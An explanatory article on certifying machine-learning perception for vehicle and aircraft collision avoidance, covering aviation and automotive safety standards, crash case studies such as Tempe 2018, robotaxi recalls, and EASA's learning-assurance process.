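# Certifying machine-learning perception for collision avoidance, and the role of independent safety monitors

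## What has to be certified, and why learned perception does not fit the rules

Perception is the part of a vehicle's control system that uses sensor data to work out what objects are around the vehicle, where they are and how fast they move. Cars with automatic braking, robotaxis, drones and some experimental aircraft systems now do much of this work with deep neural networks. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and can have many millions of them. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples, so no programmer writes the network's rules by hand. The automotive and aviation industries hold safety-critical software to strict standards that engineers drew up with hand-written rules in mind.

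### From the sensor to the brakes

A collision-avoidance system works as a chain. A camera, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) produces raw measurements, typically tens of times a second. A detector, now usually a neural network, takes each camera frame or scan and outputs a list of boxes with labels such as "pedestrian" or "aircraft", each with a score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes across successive frames into objects with a position and a velocity, and drops objects that the detector has not reported for a while. A planner uses the tracked objects to compute a path or a decision to brake. The chain ends with the brakes and steering of a car, the flight controls of an aircraft or, where a pilot does the flying, a warning on a display.

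A missed detection occurs when the detector fails to report an object that is present, such as a pedestrian. One missed frame does little harm, because the tracker carries the object forward at its last velocity. A longer gap is dangerous because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, more than the roughly 12 metres it needs to stop under hard braking on a dry road. Consecutive frames are nearly the same picture, so the low sun or odd posture that caused a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next. Misses are therefore not independent, and a detector that misses one frame in ten can miss thirty in a row far more often than multiplying the per-frame rates would predict. Later stages do not correct the error, since the planner has no object to brake for and may plan a path through the spot where the person stands.

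A false alarm is a reported obstacle where there is none. In a car, if the tracker confirms it over a few frames, the planner brakes hard even though the road ahead is clear, and the driver behind may not stop in time. In an aircraft, a false alarm can interrupt a good landing or start a turn towards real traffic. Lowering the score threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

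Airliners already avoid each other without learned perception, mostly by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that the newest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, replaced scenario-based design with risk models developed through machine learning. But those models evaluate manoeuvres rather than detect aircraft in images. Cameras and neural networks are used to detect objects that do not reply to interrogation, such as a bird, a glider without a transponder or a van on the runway.

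### Who gives the approval

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to stated requirements. In aviation, the third party is the authority (the FAA, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA), and the manufacturer must show it that a design complies with the airworthiness rules before the design may enter service.

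In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies to the dealer that a vehicle complies with the federal safety standards, and fixes a permanent label to the vehicle to show it (49 USC 30115). Federal law forbids the sale of a new vehicle without that certification, but no official has to countersign it. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states in its *OVSC Mission* that it issues no approvals. Instead, each year it selects vehicles, buys them from ordinary dealerships and sends them to contract laboratories for testing. An apparent failure starts an investigation, which may lead to a recall. The laboratories test the performance of the finished vehicle, not how its software was developed.

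International rules for driverless vehicles are moving closer to the aviation model. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported from the news agency AFP. Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same text under a 1998 agreement, which carries no such mutual recognition. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds the yardstick: the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system. (The two reports disagree on timing. WAM gave about a month until entry into force; a UN official told AFP to expect January 2027.)

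### How safe is safe enough

Aviation sets absolute targets based on the harm a failure would do, rather than comparative ones such as "as good as a competent driver." The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the official guidance on aircraft systems, sorts failure conditions into five classes. The last column of the table below gives the matching levels of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, from A (strictest) to E.

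| Failure condition | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | May be probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
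| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The bottom row is the target of one in a billion flight hours, which applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA guidance traces it to the British authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

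Section 25.1309, the regulation for transport aircraft that the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and also that it not result from a single failure. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, so they may not leave a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone is enough to cause the accident. The guidance also counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This matters for perception because the guidance's list of common causes, conditions that can make supposedly separate channels fail together, includes a sensor that feeds several systems.

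A camera that looks for other aircraft protects against an outside event, so the FAA lets the applicant combine the probability of the event with the probability that the protection fails. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft meets another without a transponder on a collision course once in 100,000 hours, and that the detector misses one such aircraft in 10,000. The product, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is low enough, but the design still fails because one missed detection is enough for the collision. The FAA makes an exception only where the outside conditions are extremely remote, about 10⁻⁷ per hour or rarer, and this encounter is a hundred times too frequent. On the road, even the combined probability is too high. A city car may meet people about to step into its path five times an hour, and the same detector would then miss one of them every 2,000 hours, though in most of those cases the pedestrian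 would stop or another safeguard would work.

Such numbers are also hard to apply to software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out, but a design error causes the same failure every time the triggering condition occurs. The FAA restricts its probability figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex functions that cannot be tested exhaustively, it instead accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, reviewing, testing and keeping records. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this process must be, and the levels of DO-178C are grades of that rigour.

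Carmakers use a similar scheme in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Aviation derives the level from severity, while ISO 26262 also considers how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters and how well a driver could keep control. This last factor is hard to rate in a car without a driver. The numerical targets in ISO 26262 cover only random hardware failures.

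Tambon and colleagues describe a gap in how automotive safety standards cover learned perception. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network may miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when the processor is sound and the code runs exactly as intended. A companion standard, ISO/PAS 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses such hazards. However, the version they reviewed gave no strict criteria for the typical weaknesses of learned systems, such as their handling of inputs unlike the training data.

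### Where a trained network breaks the assumptions

The difficulty of certifying learned perception starts with the requirement. A hand-written emergency-braking rule, by contrast, might require full braking when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds and the closing speed exceeds 10 km/h. Both quantities are measurable, a programmer can write the comparison in one line, and a tester can try values on either side of each limit.

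The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is neither precise nor fully testable. Nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and it is unclear whether the word covers a child on a scooter, a worker half inside a manhole, or a passenger climbing out of a taxi with only one leg in view. The requirement also doesn't specify the distance at which the duty begins, and a person far enough away takes up only six pixels. No finite test can confirm that a detector finds every pedestrian. Because the requirement sets no limit on false alarms, a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere in every image would satisfy it.

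Engineers can write a checkable requirement instead, for example that the network must report 99.9 per cent of the labelled pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in a given test set, with at most one false box per thousand images. But this requirement covers only performance on that test set, as judged against labels that people drew. Meeting it predicts performance on the road only if the test set resembles the road in every respect that affects the network's output, and no engineer has listed those respects, because training determined them. More generally, Tambon and colleagues argue that programmers build conventional software deductively, from rules, whereas training derives the rules inductively from data, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

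Traceability fails next. DO-178C requires developers to link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of those lines and to the test results, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets out. The links run backwards too. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this two-way tracing ensures that developers have addressed every requirement and that every line of code is there for a reason. In a network the behaviour lies in the weights. A single unit in a typical network computes

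output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are pixel values or the outputs of earlier units, the w's are weights and b is one more trained number. Thousands of such units feed thousands of others. A small change to w₁ shifts the result a little for pedestrians, lorries and empty roads alike, so there is no requirement to which w₁ belongs. *Formal and Practical Elements* contrasts this with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, whose parameters engineers derive from physics or from requirements.

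Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, level B also requires every outcome of every decision, and level A adds evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. In ordinary code, if no test enters the branch for "speed above 60", then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there. A neural network has hardly any branches of this kind. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test case can yield 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers cannot try every input instead, because a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million values with 256 possible levels each, and the number of different images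 has some 15 million digits.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) works through the DO-178C objectives one at a time for an actual vision network, aiming for level C, two steps below the strictest. It reports that directly identifying the network's derived requirements is practically infeasible because of the traceability problem. It finds no relevant metric for the objective on covering low-level requirements, and it leaves statement coverage out of scope as unrepresentative. It still presents the classifier as certifiable, with substitutes for some objectives. An applicant has to argue for these substitutes, whereas a conventional program would pass or fail the original objectives.

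Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that similar inputs produce consistent responses, so randomness is not the problem people often suppose it to be. The FAA roadmap separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and initial approvals concern the learned ones. A frozen network can still be consistently wrong, most likely where the training data were thin.

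Engineers try to contain this risk by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a robotaxi, it might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, without snow. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in meetings with industry, has used the ODD to distinguish a model's intended behaviour (its output for inputs inside the domain) from its unintended behaviour (its output for inputs outside it). The FAA also expects the developer's data to cover the valid inputs.

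An operational design domain (ODD) is written in words, but the network receives pixels, so its inputs can change in ways the ODD does not describe. A change in the make-up of the inputs between training and use is called distribution shift. For example, suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector collected their images before rental e-scooters reached the city. After the scooters arrive, people ride upright at 20 km/h, and few if any of the training images look like that. The street, the speed limit and the weather are all still within the ODD. The network will still produce boxes and scores for these images, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the scores will drop when an image is unfamiliar.

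SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" numbered AIR6988, reviews the existing aerospace standards for software, hardware and systems and assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, issued the same document as ER-022. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its main concerns as requirements that exist only as data, gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour that conventional testing is poor at finding, outputs that the designers cannot explain, and probabilistic results passed to systems designed for definite ones. The SAE document concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own. The processor and the code that runs the network still go through the conventional process, but that process cannot provide assurance for the content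 of the weights. The FAA roadmap similarly states that conventional techniques depend on a designer being able to explain every aspect of a design, and that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

New guidance will start with the lower levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept applications with a machine-learning component at level A or B, and that it does not lower a component's level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system. They expected a joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE in mid-2026 that would cover levels C and D, but there was no agreement yet on anything higher. These limits may well allow an advisory display for a pilot who is also looking out of the window, but they exclude a system that has to avoid other aircraft by itself, because a mid-air collision is catastrophic on any reading of the table.

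Engineers and regulators have four broad answers to this problem. The first is to certify the network through its data and training, using learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the developers found and corrected the errors in both. The second, preferred by researchers in formal verification, is to prove mathematical bounds on what the network can output for whole ranges of inputs. The third, more common for road vehicles than for aircraft, holds that the network's internals matter little and that the public should judge the whole vehicle by its safety record. The fourth leaves the network untrusted and adds a safety monitor, a separate component that intervenes when a collision is close and is simple enough to certify under the old rules.

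## How one perception error can cause a fatal crash

A perception error is most dangerous when the safeguards that should catch it depend on the same faulty output. A car with a dozen sensors and an emergency-braking function can still hit a pedestrian if the planner and the brakes both rely on the same incorrect entry in the list of detected objects.

### When safeguards share an error

Besides the planner, many automated vehicles have a collision-avoidance function that brakes hard when the vehicle is about to hit something. The two often use the same list of tracked objects, so neither can back up the other when the detector misses a pedestrian.

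Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, trace part of this weakness to the way detectors work. A typical network decides in one step whether an object is present and what class it belongs to, although avoiding a crash requires only the first answer. Uncertainty about the class can then cause the system to miss the object. In one common design, a box's score is the probability that it contains any object, multiplied by the probability of the most likely class. Suppose the network gives a 0.9 probability that a box contains an object and splits the class between cyclist (0.4), pedestrian (0.35) and vehicle (0.25). The score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and software with a threshold of 0.5 discards the box, even though the network put the chance of an object at 90 per cent.

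Adding sensors has limited benefit when they all feed a single network or fusion routine with a single output, as they often do. Radar can detect an object that a camera cannot distinguish from its background, and Bansal and colleagues count combining sensors in this way, known as sensor fusion, as a form of redundancy. But if the routine gives too little weight to a correct radar reading, every later stage loses that reading, as if the radar had broken. Running a second copy of the routine on another computer would protect against a failed processor but not against this error, because both copies would make the same mistake on the same input.

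The defect is also present in every other vehicle with the same software. If a brake hose bursts on one car, the hoses on the others are probably sound, but the network's weights are identical in every car. A scene that one car misreads is therefore likely to be misread by the next car that encounters it. Suppose such a scene comes up once in 100,000 hours of driving. A motorist who drives an hour a day would encounter it less than once in 270 years, while a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter it every two and a half days.

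These failures tend to cluster because cars from one fleet pass the same place on the same day. On 19 April 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove into construction zones around Phoenix five times. On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from the recall papers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cites a failure to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards on the freeway, so it is unclear how much of this was due to perception.

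An operator can repair its whole fleet at once by sending new software over the air, but an inadequate repair also reaches every car. Waymo finished a fleet-wide update in November 2025, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed another recall, over closed freeway lanes, but had no remedy yet. It had already taken its cars off US freeways, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

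### Tempe, second by second

The best-documented fatal case is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from data the car had recorded. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and was testing it on a fixed route with one operator behind the wheel. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h (45 mph, the speed limit) when Herzberg, pushing a bicycle, began to cross from the left where there was no crosswalk.

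| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
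| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an object at Herzberg's position for more than five seconds but did not determine that she was walking across the road. Tracking software normally estimates velocity by comparing an object's successive positions. Uber's software stopped using the earlier positions whenever the classification changed, which left it with one position and no velocity, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted longer, the software also used a typical goal for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. The NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design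 did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Sensor fusion also discarded a useful measurement. The radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that Uber's fusion scheme gave some sensors priority over others and newer detections priority over older ones, and that when the lidar detected an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software treated it as a new object with no velocity. It is unclear whether the radar alone would have done better, since it had classified her as a vehicle.

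The software changed its plan or began to avoid a hazard only if an object's predicted path crossed the car's own. For about four seconds it predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, so it did neither. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the car's lane, and there was no longer room to steer past her.

The car did not brake hard even then. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when that second began.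 When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe. The car struck Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph). The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that the lost tracking history mattered more than the one-second suppression of braking, because it used up the time in which the car could have stopped. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped in about 42. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away and could not have stopped, since within Uber's limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. The suppression still affected the force of the impact. Police in Tempe calculated that the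 car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, full braking from 1.2 seconds would have taken off more than half the car's speed, even if the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to respond.

Uber had relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to stop putting a second operator in each car. Every Volvo XC90 in Uber's test fleet ran the same software version. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, though presumably with earlier versions on most of those trips.

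Uber later revised the software with this crash in mind. The new version keeps the tracking history when a classification changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid the collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber itself told the NTSB that this version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

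The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which used Volvo's radar and camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake. City Safety and Volvo's other driver-assistance functions shut down whenever Uber's software took control. The two companies gave the NTSB two reasons: Volvo's and Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

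Volvo then simulated what City Safety would have done. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on the video from the car, using the SUV's known position and speed. In the simulation the system recognised her as a hazard at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it arrived late enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph).

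Volvo was testing its own product, though, and assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber's forward camera first recorded her about two seconds before the collision, by which time the simulated system had already identified her. The investigators cautioned that a similar dashcam recording made the street look considerably darker than it was. City Safety could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

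The NTSB's conclusion was more cautious than the simulation results. The agency found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by switching off Volvo's City Safety system without fully replacing it, which raised the risk of testing on public roads. Even so, Tempe is the case in which a second channel had the clearest chance of saving a life. City Safety did not depend on Uber's classifications, and even late braking would have given Herzberg time to get across or meant that the car hit her at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving.

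### Later recalls and investigations

Most later evidence comes from recall filings. The manufacturer writes these, so the stated cause is the company's account, not an independent investigator's finding.

On 23 March 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, an affiliate of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the software first perceived both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* explains that the software had predicted the rear section's movement from the expected path of the hidden front section. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h. Cruise recalled 300 units and had updated all of them by 25 March, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement. A second channel could plausibly have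 changed the outcome, because the rear section was directly ahead and a monitor that measured only the gap and the closing speed would not have needed to model how the bus bends. No published test supports that inference in the way that Volvo's simulation does for the Tempe crash.

A Waymo robotaxi also crashed after losing sight of something, on 8 May 2026. A police officer had waved it to a stop at an intersection, but cross-traffic briefly hid the officer, and the stopped car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to the filing as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo completed the update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall that month. A collision monitor would probably have helped less than in the Cruise crash, because the other vehicle was hidden until late, and staying stopped while the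 officer was out of view required remembering the signal rather than measuring distance.

In other filings it is unclear whether perception failed at all. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The poles there stood level with the road, with no kerb, and the car was travelling at 8 mph (about 13 km/h), according to The Robot Report. Waymo said its update corrected an error that gave the pole a "low damage score", and it added the hard edge of the alley to its map. It recalled its entire fleet of 672 vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. The score suggests that the software registered something there but scored it too low. The safety blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) questions how such a score got through peer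 review, simulation and road tests. It guesses that testing missed the fault because the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley safely, and the problem arose only when it pulled over into an area that the map marked as safe but that contained a pole. At 13 km/h a car can stop in about a metre once it brakes hard, so a separate check for any solid object ahead had a good chance of preventing this crash.

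Chains and gates are harder to detect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed collisions with them to the way its software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection", which leaves unclear whether detection or response was at fault. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more to the agency. None caused an injury. Waymo estimated that all 1,212 recalled vehicles had the defect, and it had updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reported that NHTSA closed its investigation without further action. Waymo had claimed only that the new software made such collisions much less likely. In September 2025 one of its cars hit a hanging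 chain in a car park in Austin, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A second channel would have helped only if its sensor could detect something as thin as a chain.

Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not cross and slow down without stopping, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another detector would only have confirmed the flooding that the software had already detected.

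The largest open case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to stay ready to take over. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and raised it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Tesla had added software meant to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

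According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not found a defect so far, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect". In the letter, NHTSA asks how Tesla trained the software that recognises poor visibility, and why in 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. By October the engineering analysis covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

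If the warning software judges visibility from the same cameras, glare that hides a car ahead may also keep the software from detecting that the view is poor. Radar does not depend on visible light and might have detected the vehicle ahead in some of these crashes, but that remains an inference until investigators publish what each car recorded. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, so this crash is even weaker evidence.

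### A conventional case: the Boeing 737 MAX

The same weakness can exist without any machine learning. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Indonesian investigators traced the false reading on the Lion Air flight to a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor.

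Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Aviation's ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic failure conditions, so the rating allowed a design with one sensor. Uber had likewise counted on a person to step in during the last seconds.

The 737 MAX already had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and Boeing's redesigned software compares the two and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This check is simple because both sensors measure the same angle. In the Tempe crash, the software reported no sensor failure, and Uber's radar and lidar produced different descriptions of the same woman, with no single number to compare. The 737 MAX can also fly safely with MCAS disabled, whereas a car at 70 km/h still has to brake or steer after its perception fails.

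## The case for certifying the network through its data and training

Ordinary software contains design errors too, as MCAS did, and nobody can say how many remain in a finished program. Aviation authorities accept such software if the developer followed a planned process that looks for errors at every stage and corrects them. Supporters of learning assurance want regulators to treat neural networks the same way. They argue that when a network misses an aircraft or a pedestrian, engineers could usually have found the cause. The training set may have held too few similar scenes, or someone may have labelled them wrongly. Training may have settled on a poor set of weights, or the outputs may have shifted when engineers moved the network to the onboard computer. On this view, a developer who searches for such errors methodically, corrects them and has independent staff check the work deserves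 as much trust as the developer of a conventional program.

EASA set out this view in its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024), which gives early guidance to companies that want to use machine learning in aviation systems. The developer must find and correct the errors, and must also show that the learned component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises and is robust. A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training inputs. It is robust if noise, small disturbances or unfavourable conditions do not disrupt its output.

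EASA keeps the conventional requirements process for the system as a whole but changes it one level down, where programmers would normally turn detailed requirements into code. At that level, the evidence has to cover the data, the training and the tests of the trained model.

### The W-shaped process, applied to a traffic detector

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and integration and testing up the right. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision software for aircraft, added a second V for data and training, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) illustrates the process with Daedalean's visual traffic detector, which looks for other aircraft with or without transponders.

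The detector works on 12-megapixel colour images from a camera in the aircraft's nose. Conventional software masks out the parts of each image that show the aircraft itself and cuts the rest into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The neural network searches each tile and draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft, and a conventional tracker links the boxes over time. About once a second, the system outputs each confirmed track with its position, size and time to collision, and indicates whether it measured these values or extrapolated them from earlier images.

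The process starts with requirements for the complete system. Cima and colleagues describe one use in which a pilot sees the traffic on a display and another in which a fully autonomous flight computer acts on it. Both have the same operating conditions: good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground, between one hour after sunrise and one hour before sunset.

The developer then has to derive requirements for the network in terms of pixels, its only input. Suppose the aircraft needs 30 seconds of warning and two light aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 100 metres per second. The detector must then find the other aircraft at three kilometres. If the camera's 4,290 columns of pixels cover 75 degrees, a ten-metre wingspan at that distance is about 11 pixels wide. A testable requirement would state what share of aircraft at least 11 pixels wide the network has to report,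 and how many false detections it may add.

The requirements also have to define what counts as a detection, because applying a threshold only to the most likely class can discard a probable aircraft. In one of the CoDANN examples, no single class scores above 0.4, but the classes for airborne objects add up to 0.8. The software can apply its threshold to either figure, and Cima and colleagues make the choice depend on the needs of the system that receives the output. For collision avoidance, adding the classes is safer, though it produces more false alarms.

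Operating conditions are hard to state precisely. The limits around sunrise and sunset exclude the lowest sun in most places, but in Oslo in late December the noon sun is less than 7 degrees above the horizon, so a pilot could fly towards a low sun all day without leaving the stated conditions. EASA asks for a separate operational design domain for the learned component, in which a developer could limit the sun's elevation directly. But developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that proposes its own method.

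In the next step, data management, the developer collects and labels images and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks and a test set for the final evaluation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives require the developer to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and then verify the data against that definition.

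For the detector, completeness means having images from across the operating conditions. Even a coarse grid of four aircraft types, five distances, four backgrounds and six sun positions has 480 combinations. The developer can count the images for each combination. If hardly any show gliders against snow, the developer can send up a camera aircraft to film some. Such checks are much of the appeal of learning assurance because they can expose a weakness before the detector enters service. However, they can only expose gaps in the categories somebody listed, so a full grid may contain no paragliders if nobody listed them.

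Labelling errors can damage both training and testing. If a labeller overlooks a distant glider in a training image, the training procedure treats that patch of sky as empty and pushes the network towards ignoring gliders. If the same error occurs in the test set, the test scores a missed glider as correct and a detected one as a false alarm.

The data must also be divided carefully between the training and test sets. If the camera films an encounter at ten images a second and the developer distributes the images at random, nearly identical pictures of the same aircraft will end up in both sets, and the network will score better on the test than it would on new encounters. Assigning each flight entirely to one set avoids this.

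### From training to the onboard computer

Before training starts, the developer fixes the metrics, the candidate network designs, the method for choosing among them and the computers and software to be used. The metric deserves the most thought, because two networks with the same score can fail in different ways. One that finds aircraft in 95 per cent of images might miss every aircraft in an occasional frame, and the tracker can fill that gap. Another might miss one aircraft in twenty from first appearance to last.

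Training then runs in a cycle. The training procedure adjusts the weights, and the engineers measure the result on the validation set, change the settings and try again until they have a best candidate. They evaluate that candidate on the test set, which they have not used before. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set. If a team tests fifty networks and keeps the highest scorer, part of that score is luck, and the network will do worse on new flights.

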